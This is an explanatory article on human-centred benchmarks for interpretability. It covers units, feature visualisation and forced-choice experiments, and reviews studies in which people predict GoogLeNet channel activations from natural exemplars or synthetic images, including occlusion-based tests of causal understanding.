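# Human-centred benchmarks for evaluating interpretability methods

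## What is a network unit, and what would it mean to understand one?

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training on data sets the numbers that govern those calculations. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody decides what each part of the finished network should do. Many interpretability methods therefore try to explain what individual parts respond to. Human-centred benchmarks test these methods by showing people an explanation of some part of a network and asking them to predict how that part will respond to new inputs.

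### Units and activations

GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, is a network that classifies photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel in it that responds to dog heads, whichever way they face. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. These pathways inhibit each other, and the channel combines them.

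A convolutional layer, the main building block of such classifiers, applies each of its filters at every position in the image. Each filter's output is a channel, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Averaging the grid gives a single number for the whole image, the channel's activation. The dog-head channel should have a high activation for a portrait of a spaniel and a low one for a picture of an empty road.

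More generally, a unit is any single quantity inside a network that researchers explain on its own, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A unit can be a single neuron, which in a convolutional layer means one cell of a channel's grid. It can also be a direction in activation space. If a layer has 500 neurons, its state for any input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers, such as 0.6 times neuron 12 plus 0.8 times neuron 40. Researchers also get units, which they call features, from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's activations into many learned directions, with only a few active at a time.

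Whether a single neuron is a sensible unit depends on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If you scrambled an embedding's coordinates with a linear transformation and undid it in the next layer's weights, the model would compute exactly what it did before, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, that function encourages meaningful features to line up with individual neurons, but they often still don't. Larger units have similar problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads, the components that move information between words, also respond to mixtures of things, and that some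 representations seem to span several layers.

### Exemplars, synthetic images and words

Natural exemplars are the simplest explanation of a unit. A program runs a large set of real images or texts through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and displays the inputs with the highest values. For the dog-head channel, these are photographs of dogs. A researcher can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately. But things occur together in photographs. If most dogs in the collection wore collars, a viewer could not tell from the top images whether the channel responds to the head or the collar.

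Feature visualisation creates an image from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. Written as an objective, the method looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a regularisation penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search starts from random noise. The program runs the image through the network, reads off the activation and computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the objective would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient,

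x ← x + η∇ₓ[ a(x) − λR(x) ]

with η as the step size, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 such steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size as it goes.

Without regularisation, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but in which a person sees nothing. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which also suppresses genuine edges. Others add a learned model of what photographs look like, which makes it unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the added model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mainly relied on random transformations. Before each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so that only patterns that survive small disturbances could build up. They also optimised the image's frequency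 components instead of its raw pixels. The picture therefore depends on the method as well as the unit, which is one reason to doubt that attractive visualisations are accurate.

Another channel in GoogLeNet illustrates the risk. Its plain visualisation shows eyes above downward curves, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that it responds to the tops of dog heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together and optimised them partly to differ from each other. Some of these images had no eyes, and the channel turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Anyone who had relied on the first image would not have expected the channel to respond to the spoon.

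A written description explains a unit in words, such as "dog heads from any angle". A person can write one after looking at exemplars, or a program can produce one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) mentions work that uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to find descriptions of vision units. Descriptions are quick to read and easy to search, but a short phrase leaves many cases undecided, such as whether a wolf, a toy dog or a cartoon dog counts.

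In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) lists examples, visualisations and text as types of post-hoc explanation. These can convey useful information about a model without describing how it works. Exemplars of the dog-head channel, for instance, do not show the left-facing and right-facing pathways that feed it.

### Units with several meanings

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. Olah and colleagues report a GoogLeNet channel that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share.

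The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can assign features to these directions, but the features then interfere, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when each feature is rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that were given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

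Something similar seems to happen with cars in GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer, and in the next layer they found the car feature spread over several channels that mostly detect dogs. A channel that looks like a dog detector in its top images may also carry information about cars. Polysemanticity and superposition are separate ideas, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a layer with enough dimensions for all its features will still have polysemantic neurons if the features' directions do not line up with the neurons.

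### Two demands on a method

Olah and colleagues chose the dog-head channel as an illustration, and a method that explains it well might do badly on the channel next to it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ask how well the hand-picked images in publications represent all the units of a network. The remedy is to choose units at random. Zimmermann and colleagues first draw a layer at random and then a unit from it, which keeps the later layers, where most channels usually are, from dominating the sample. The first demand on an interpretability method is therefore that it work on units nobody selected in advance, though a defender of the method could object that a polysemantic channel was the wrong thing to explain in the first place.

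The second demand is that the explanation should give people information they can use, and what counts as useful depends on their purpose. Lipton warns that "interpretability" names several distinct goals. Some researchers want grounds for trusting a model. Others want hypotheses about causes in the outside world, assurance that the model will still work when conditions change, extra information for a human decision-maker, or evidence that decisions are fair. A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. If trust means only confidence that a model is accurate, measuring its accuracy is enough and no explanation is necessary. But measured accuracy would not reveal the problem in a medical case that Lipton describes, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more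 aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept that researchers often treat as a single property.

### Why prediction became the test

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Prediction is an attractive test for a single unit because a computer can calculate the unit's activation for any image. Every question therefore has a correct answer, and nobody has to judge whether a participant's account of the unit sounds right. Prediction is also fairly neutral between Lipton's goals, since an explanation of what a unit responds to seems unlikely to serve any of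 them unless it helps people tell which inputs activate the unit.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier, but it measures something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much evaluation rested on the idea that one knows interpretability when one sees it. They divided the alternatives by how much they involve people and real work:

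- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the help of an explanation, and the researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Such studies give the strongest evidence and cost the most.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it in large numbers.
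- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people at all. A formal measure stands in for them, such as how few variables a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure in question.

Experiments in which people predict activations are human-grounded, and they adapt two tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose. In forward simulation, a participant receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim designed the tasks for whole models, but both can be applied to units. For example, a participant can predict how strongly the dog-head channel will respond to a photograph, or which change to the photograph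 would weaken the response. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it an open problem how far success at the simplified task carries over to real work.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) gave another reason to insist on prediction. They argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and too rarely stated what evidence would prove an intuition wrong. A vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. Their example, borrowed from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to images of random static. A search for its ideal input may end with a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates it. They asked for hypotheses that could be proved wrong, measurements instead of selected pictures, baselines, and controlled experiments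 with people whenever a method is supposed to inform people.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a claim. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" is too vague to test. A much better version is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective those neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing those directions should do more damage. Similarly, "this channel responds to dog heads" becomes falsifiable when someone who claims it has to predict which of two new photographs will activate the channel more.

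Passing such a test establishes less than Leavitt and Morcos want, because the test concerns only what activates a unit, not what the unit does to the rest of the network. They cite experiments in which easily described neurons mattered no more to a network's accuracy than confusing ones. Claims about effects require interventions, such as changing a unit and observing the output. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable, but it often lacks stable units, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure.

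### How a forced-choice test works

Most of the human experiments on vision models use a two-alternative forced choice, a format from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. In the version that Zimmermann and colleagues use, the participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine at the opposite extreme. Two query images appear between these sets. Only one activates the unit strongly, and the participant must pick it. The share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar name "binary forced choice" for a different task with no correct answer, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they find better.

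Making participants choose between two options, only one of which is right, prevents their readiness to say yes from affecting their scores. If they only had to say whether a unit responds to an image, a generous person would say yes more often than a cautious one who understood the unit equally well. With a forced choice, someone who knows nothing will be right half the time on average, so scores have to be interpreted relative to this 50% chance level. If a participant guesses whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 80% corresponds to knowing it on 60% of trials, because guessing on the other 40% adds another 20 points.

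Scores for individual units are unreliable when few people judge each one. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, 30 people judged each unit. If all 30 guessed, the unit would still score at least 60%, or 18 correct answers, nearly one time in five. Averages over many units vary much less.

The chance level also assumes that participants can't tell from the query images alone which one activates the unit more strongly. This may be false. Strongly activating photographs could tend to show one clear object in the centre, while weakly activating ones show blank backgrounds. A participant could then learn to pick the clearer picture without looking at the explanation, especially since participants in these experiments find out after each trial whether they were right. A control condition in which people see the query images and no explanation can test for this. Borowski and colleagues included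 one, and performance there was close to chance. The benefit of an explanation is the score with it minus the score without it.

The choice of query images also determines how hard the test is. Borowski and colleagues deliberately took theirs from the extremes of the activation range to estimate the most that the explanations could help. Participants who score well on such pairs could still make much poorer predictions for the ordinary images in between.

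## Can people predict a unit's response from the images that excite it most?

Borowski and colleagues tested how much feature visualisations help people predict what a network will do. Many researchers were convinced that these synthetic images revealed what a unit detects, but critics doubted it. Earlier human studies of explanations had dealt with models' final decisions, and Borowski and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether people can predict activations in intermediate layers. They included natural exemplars as a simple baseline, and these helped people more than the feature visualisations did.

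### What a participant saw and did

Participants sat in a darkened room, 60 cm from a screen. In the standard version of the task, the screen showed nine images on the right that activated one channel strongly and nine on the left that activated it weakly, a layout that Zimmermann and colleagues later adopted. All 18 were photographs in some blocks of trials and feature visualisations in others. For the visualisations on the left, the program had optimised the pixels to minimise the channel's activation. The two query images in the centre were always photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and the participant had to pick the one from the top.

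Each query image came with the numbers 1 ("not confident"), 2 ("somewhat confident") and 3 ("very confident"), so a single click recorded both the choice and the confidence. There was no time limit, but the computer measured how long each answer took. After each answer, a green frame marked the correct image.

Nobody told participants what the channel might detect or which layer it came from. Lay participants heard that the images on the right were a computer program's "favourite images" and were asked to find another. On the project's web page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as choosing which central image is more similar to those on the right. Participants said afterwards that they had used colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. Four of them trusted their gut feeling about the synthetic images more than longer reflection.

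A person can therefore answer correctly without being able to say what the channel detects. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) use a very similar trial but interpret the score more narrowly, as a measure of visual coherence. Coherence is high when people can recognise a common pattern in the strongly activating images and find it again in new ones.

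### The two experiments

Borowski and colleagues ran the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set through GoogLeNet and, for each channel, ranked them by how strongly they activated it. The strongly activating query image ranked between 91st and 110th, and the weakly activating one was among the lowest 20. Different participants saw different photographs for the same channel, so that the result would not depend on a few particular pictures. The team generated the synthetic images using the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert with its published settings, including the term that makes images of the same unit differ from each other.

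Experiment I had ten participants, all of whom knew convolutional networks. GoogLeNet consists largely of nine blocks, each with four parallel branches that use different filter sizes or a pooling step. Borowski and colleagues randomly chose one channel from each branch of every block, 36 in total, and added nine that looked especially easy to interpret. Each participant judged all 45 channels under three conditions, with different query images each time: with feature visualisations, with natural exemplars and without reference images. This produced 450 answers per condition.

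Experiment II compared ways of presenting an explanation. Participants saw either one or nine strongly activating reference images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. The 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, each completed 20 trials for every combination. The experiment used 80 randomly chosen channels from five of the nine blocks.

Both experiments included catch trials, in which one query image was an exact copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II, so inattention can't explain much of the results below.

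### Natural exemplars helped more

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with feature visualisations and in 92 ± 2% with natural exemplars. The margins are two standard errors of the participants' average scores. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on about 64% and 84% of trials, respectively. Without reference images, they performed close to chance, although some of those trials came at the end of the session, after they had received feedback on many photographs.

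When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural exemplars than with feature visualisations, and they described themselves as very confident much more often.

The advantage held in most layers and branches. Early layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and late ones to objects or their parts. Participants could handle both, and only the lowest and highest blocks seemed slightly harder. Synthetic images did not work better in the lower layers, although Borowski and colleagues had expected them to because the patterns there are simpler.

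| Experiment and reference images | Feature visualisations | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| I: nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| II: nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| II: one strongly activating | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The single-image condition matters because publications often show one synthetic image per unit. After the same correction for guessing, a participant with one such image knew the answer on only 30% of trials. (The 65% comes from the paper's abstract, but its results section gives 64%.) Extra reference images helped in both conditions, but much more when they were photographs. Perhaps several photographs make it easier to see which elements recur and which are in one picture by chance.

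Borowski and colleagues present Experiment II as a replication, and natural exemplars again scored higher than feature visualisations in all four ways of presenting the images. With the full set of 18 reference images, the lead of natural exemplars grew from ten points in Experiment I to 19 in Experiment II, because their score barely changed while the score for feature visualisations fell by ten points. Of the 80 channels in Experiment II, 60 were new and none were hand-picked, and more than half of the participants were lay people. Any of these changes could have contributed, so the ten-point lead is one estimate among several.

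People's opinions of the synthetic images poorly reflected how much the images helped them. Before the trials, participants saw feature visualisations of three channels next to photographs that activated the same channels, and rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation, on a scale from −100 to +100. All three channels came from a published selection of interpretable ones. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged near zero, although the same people then did far better than chance with such images. In Experiment II, participants rated the three channels again at the end, and the average rose significantly for only one. A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

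### Easy and difficult channels

Accuracy varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For some channels, all ten participants in Experiment I answered correctly with both kinds of reference image. These channels seemed to separate clear object parts, such as dogs from humans, or simple shapes, such as round from angular.

The hardest channel for feature visualisations was in the sixth block, where only four of the ten participants answered correctly, compared with nine for natural exemplars. On the hardest channel for natural exemplars, in the last block, four participants were right with natural exemplars and nine with feature visualisations. Each channel had only ten answers per method, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a score as low as four. If people were right 92% of the time on a channel in the long run, they would give four or fewer correct answers out of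 ten less than once in 10,000 attempts. So the method that is better on average can fail on a unit that the other method explains well.

Borowski and colleagues inspected the images to see why some channels were difficult. These channels often had very diverse reference images, or a common element that matched no familiar concept. In other cases the cues conflicted. One query image showed a frog whose eyes and earthy colours resembled those in the strongly activating synthetic images. The weakly activating images also contained eyes, along with shapes like limbs, so the frog could have matched either set. Most participants still answered correctly. Borowski and colleagues admit that people's success often surprised them and that they don't know the reasons for it. This makes it harder to treat a high score as evidence of understanding, since even the experimenters could not always find the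 pattern that participants had apparently picked up.

### Experts, lay people and hand-picked channels

Two comparisons test how widely the results apply. The first is between experts and non-experts, because explanations that only experts could use would not help most people affected by a model. The second is between units chosen by researchers and units nobody selected in advance, because a method must also work on the latter.

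Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people (p = .44), although they had expected experts to do better. Natural exemplars beat feature visualisations in both groups, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = .53). Finer distinctions among experts showed no clear pattern. With synthetic images, participants with more experience of feature visualisation did worse in Experiment I but better in Experiment II, and some of these subgroups contained only one person.

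Participants in Experiment I scored slightly higher on the hand-picked channels than on the random ones, but the difference was not significant for feature visualisations (p = .18) or natural exemplars (p = .59). Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking matters little.

These p-values do not show that the groups are equal. A p-value of .44 means that if there were no real difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur 44% of the time. A moderate real difference might produce the same data. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that conventional p-value analysis can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

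Small samples make the problem worse. With only ten experts and 13 lay people, random variation is considerable, so only a fairly large gap between the groups would have had a good chance of reaching significance. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises replication projects that counted a study as successfully replicated when neither the original nor the repetition found a significant result. Researchers can almost always meet that standard by making their samples small enough.

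With feature visualisations, ten participants gave 90 answers for the nine hand-picked channels and 360 for the random channels. If about 82% of answers are correct and all answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is roughly nine percentage points either way. Even if both groups had scored the same, a real advantage of five or six points for hand-picked channels would still have been quite possible. That is at least half the lead of natural exemplars over feature visualisations in the same experiment.

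An equivalence test is the appropriate way to support a claim that two groups are practically the same, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say five points. The test then checks whether the data rule out differences of that size in both directions. Borowski and colleagues instead ran conventional significance tests, which check for evidence of any difference.

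When they pooled the trials with synthetic and natural reference images, however, participants did significantly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones (p = .035). They infer that there may be an effect, but a small one. But all nine hand-picked channels came from the pooling branch, whereas the random ones were spread evenly over four branches, so the comparison mixes the effect of choosing attractive channels with any effect of the branch.

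The claim that natural exemplars beat feature visualisations has much better support than the claim that expertise and selection make no difference, because the difference was large, highly significant and present among both experts and lay people. But it too has a limitation. The standard errors describe variation between participants, so they indicate how other people would probably do with the same channels, but not directly how the scores would change with other channels. The 60 new channels in Experiment II give some reassurance about the direction of the result, but less about its size.

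### Ruling out the wrong answer

The weakly activating reference images create another difficulty because they let participants answer by exclusion. Several participants in Experiment I said that when one query image obviously belonged with the weakly activating images on the left, they chose the other, whatever it showed. Experiment II therefore varied the presentation, and adding weakly activating images tended to raise scores.

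In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how often people can choose correctly by exclusion alone. They used trials from the later study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which has the same format. They kept the weakly activating reference images and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If participants needed to know what the unit responds to, their accuracy should have dropped to chance, which is 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, a newer type of model that processes an image as a grid of patches. Both results were significantly above chance. In one example, a participant can easily tell from the weakly activating images that the unit is not a corn detector, and can reject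 the query image on that basis without knowing what the unit detects.

The condition without reference images in Borowski and colleagues' study could not reveal this shortcut, because it removed both sets of images at once. People performed at chance in that condition, but this does not show that those who answered correctly with all 18 images understood what activates the channel.

Participants who use the left-hand images to answer by exclusion may also be relying on a distinction that hardly affects the network's output. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. The left-hand images, which activate the channel weakly, had strongly negative values, so much of what distinguishes them from photographs with activations near zero never reaches the next layer.

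However, exclusion probably explains only a modest part of the scores. The 60% that Colin and colleagues found is far below the 92% for natural exemplars. Natural exemplars also beat feature visualisations when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no left-hand side.

### Were photographs an unfair test?

Some of the advantage of natural exemplars may come from their resemblance to the query images, which were also photographs. Participants who saw feature visualisations had to relate strange synthetic patterns to ordinary scenes.

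Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection to testing on natural images and gave two replies. First, people who use a model in practice want to understand how it treats natural inputs, so the test should use them. Second, supporters of feature visualisation had argued that synthetic images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they don't rely on real photographs. If so, synthetic images should have helped people predict responses to photographs at least as well as real photographs did.

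They also considered whether the synthetic images were too extreme. These images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Stopping the optimisation early, when the activation reached the level of the best photographs, removed this difference. But the resulting images looked no more natural, had much weaker colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Matching the activations would therefore not have helped feature visualisation in the comparison.

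The first reply is convincing about prediction on ordinary photographs, but it leaves open whether participants had identified the cause of the activation. Suppose again that most of the dogs in a collection wear collars. A participant who sees nine photographs of dogs with collars may decide that the channel responds to collars. If the query image also shows a dog with a collar, the participant will answer correctly despite being wrong about the cause. Feature visualisation is meant to prevent this mistake, but a test on unaltered photographs does little to measure that benefit. Separating the cause from features that merely appear alongside it requires changing the photograph itself, for example by covering the collar, and later experiments made changes of this kind.

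### The most favourable conditions

The query images came from the extremes, so the trials for any one channel left out more than 99% of the 50,000 photographs. A later mathematical proof shows exactly how little one can infer about the rest of a function from its extremes.

The scores are not a strict upper limit on how much the explanations can help. Borowski and colleagues note that better settings for individual layers might have improved the synthetic images, and that participants might have done better if they had known where in the network a channel was or had seen synthetic and natural images together. Still, the image pairs were easy, so poor performance counts heavily against an explanation, because there is little reason to expect it to do better on harder pairs. The 65% for a single feature visualisation therefore counts against the common practice of publishing one synthetic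 image per unit. The 92% for natural exemplars is harder to interpret, since it might fall a lot with less extreme photographs. GoogLeNet was also a generous choice, because many researchers considered it unusually interpretable. Only later studies tried harder query images and other models.

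## Can people predict how changing an image changes a unit's response?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed that feature visualisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause, such as the rest of a dog's face when the unit responds to the eyes. Borowski and colleagues could not test this claim with unaltered photographs.

Comments on that study, including some from Olah, led much of the same team to run another. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that anyone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response changes when part of the image is covered. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should lower its activation a lot, while covering a paw should barely change it.

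### How a trial works

The two query images in each trial are copies of one of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. A 90 × 90 pixel square hides a different part of each copy. The square covers 40% of the image's width and height, or 16% of its area, and has the average colour of the pixels underneath.

A program chooses the positions by trying the square everywhere and recording the activation each time. If xₚ is the photograph with the square at position p, the two copies use

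p_low = argminₚ a(xₚ) and p_high = argmaxₚ a(xₚ)

At p_low the square hides the part of the image that most affects the unit's activation, and at p_high it hides a part that has little effect. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, which is the one with the square at p_high. The instructions referred only to images that a machine "favoured", not to networks or activations. In practice, participants had to work out what the reference images had in common and choose the copy that showed more of it.

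This task is a simpler version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, in which people have to come up with the change themselves. It also removes two shortcuts that the earlier design allowed. Participants cannot use weakly activating reference images to rule out the wrong answer, because none are shown. And because both query images show the same scene, participants cannot simply choose the photograph that looks generally more like the references.

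Covering part of an image with a grey square could in principle disrupt the network so much that we could learn little about how it responds to ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's five most likely labels before and after adding the square. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images.

### Five sets of reference images

Participants saw one of the following:

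- nine feature visualisations, made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method;
- nine natural exemplars;
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four feature visualisations, since researchers often look at both together;
- nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the one square that was most important to the unit;
- no reference images at all.

The 18 units were half of the randomly chosen channels from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, those in two of the four branches. Each unit had ten different query photographs, so that the result would not depend on one picture. In each condition, 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged every unit once, which gave 900 answers. Nobody took part in more than one condition.

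Paid online participants may answer carelessly, so the researchers set five checks in advance and excluded anyone who failed one. Participants had to answer a block of four practice trials perfectly within five attempts and get at least two of three very easy catch trials right. They could not choose the same side every time, and they had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. The group without reference images had lower minimum times and did not have to pass the practice trials, which had no obvious answer without references.

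### All the explanations helped equally little

In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the two first authors also answered the trials themselves to estimate how well a fully motivated person could do. The margins are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Natural exemplars | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
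| Mixture | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Blurred natural exemplars | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for feature visualisations, but its results section gives 67 ± 4%. The abstract on the project's web page also has 67%, so this is probably the correct figure.)

Online participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from each other. Combining the margins of error for feature visualisations and natural exemplars gives a difference of zero, plus or minus about five points. Feature visualisations could therefore still have a small advantage, which would matter given that the total benefit of reference images was only seven points. But if feature visualisations isolated the cause of a unit's response and natural exemplars did not, the results should have shown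 a clear gap between them, and they did not.

Perhaps most surprisingly, participants scored no higher with the blurred photographs than with ordinary ones, even though the blurring showed them which part of each reference image mattered. So finding that part was probably not the main difficulty. People may have seen the right part without knowing which aspect of it to look for in a new picture. However, blurring also removes context, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

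Carelessness is unlikely to explain why participants scored similarly in every condition. The authors took the test carefully themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The online participants also seem to have looked at the reference images, since they took six to nine seconds per trial with them and about four without.

Better evidence comes from Zimmermann and colleagues' online repetition of Borowski and colleagues' experiment, with 130 participants per condition. Participants chose correctly in 84 ± 3% of trials with natural exemplars and 65 ± 3% with feature visualisations, compared with 92% and 82% in the laboratory. Online participants can therefore do much better with one kind of explanation than another when the task allows it. Natural exemplars led by 19 points when the query images were two different photographs, but had no lead when they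 were two copies of the same photograph. This fits the suspicion that natural exemplars had helped because of their general resemblance to the query images, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### What people can guess from the picture alone

Participants without reference images had no information about the unit, yet they were right 60% of the time. They received no feedback during the main trials, so they could not have learnt the answers as they went. They could probably guess from the photograph itself what a network trained to recognise objects would respond to. For example, when one square covers a bird and the other covers empty sky, the bird is the better guess for almost any unit.

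Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far simple rules of this kind would get without any reference images:

- Choosing the copy whose square is further from the centre, on the assumption that important objects are usually in the middle, gave 49%, no better than guessing.
- Choosing the copy in which the most prominent object is less covered gave 63 ± 1%.
- Choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less variation in its pixels, such as a plain sky, gave 63%.
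- Choosing the copy whose square covers the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze, gave 61%.

The rule about prominent objects required human judgement, so three of the authors labelled the images. In 58 of the 180 trials no object clearly stood out, and the researchers replaced those answers with random choices. The 63% is the average of the three authors' scores. Using their majority vote instead raised the result to about 70%, higher than online participants scored with any explanation.

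People who had seen no explanation were right 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Those who had seen one were right 67% of the time, so the explanation added only seven points. Without the control condition, the 67% would have looked like modest but real understanding of the units.

The pattern of individual answers also suggests that participants relied heavily on the picture. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

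κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of trials on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. With two equally common answers, pₑ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.40 means agreement on 70% of trials. That was the agreement between participants who saw natural exemplars and the rule based on human gaze. They agreed less with each other (0.33). Participants who saw feature visualisations agreed with each other at only 0.14, or on about 57% of trials, which is less than the 0.28 among people who saw no reference images. The synthetic images apparently led different people to different ideas about the same unit.

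### Which units and photographs were difficult

People's performance varied much more between units than between kinds of explanation. They scored at or slightly above chance on most units, and clearly below chance on one channel in the second block. A channel in the eighth block was easy, apparently because it responds to a combination of yellow and black that was visible in both the reference and query images. Neither the reference nor the query images suggested what the second-block channel might respond to.

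Zimmermann and colleagues also found that people did better when the difference in activation between the two copies was large relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph. In the pooling branch, the rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.49. It was still 0.43 among people who saw no reference images, so large differences probably tend to occur when one square covers something conspicuous, which makes the answer easier to work out from the picture with or without an explanation.

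### What the square cannot separate

The result counts against the claim that feature visualisations give people better causal knowledge than photographs do, but the test can miss fine differences in that knowledge. For example, one participant might believe that a channel responds to dogs' eyes and another that it responds to whole faces. If one square covers most of the face and the other covers the grass, both participants will give the same answer, so the trial cannot show who is right. The program placed the squares where they changed the activation most and least, not where rival explanations would lead to different predictions. Feature visualisations might therefore contain finer causal information that this task could not detect.

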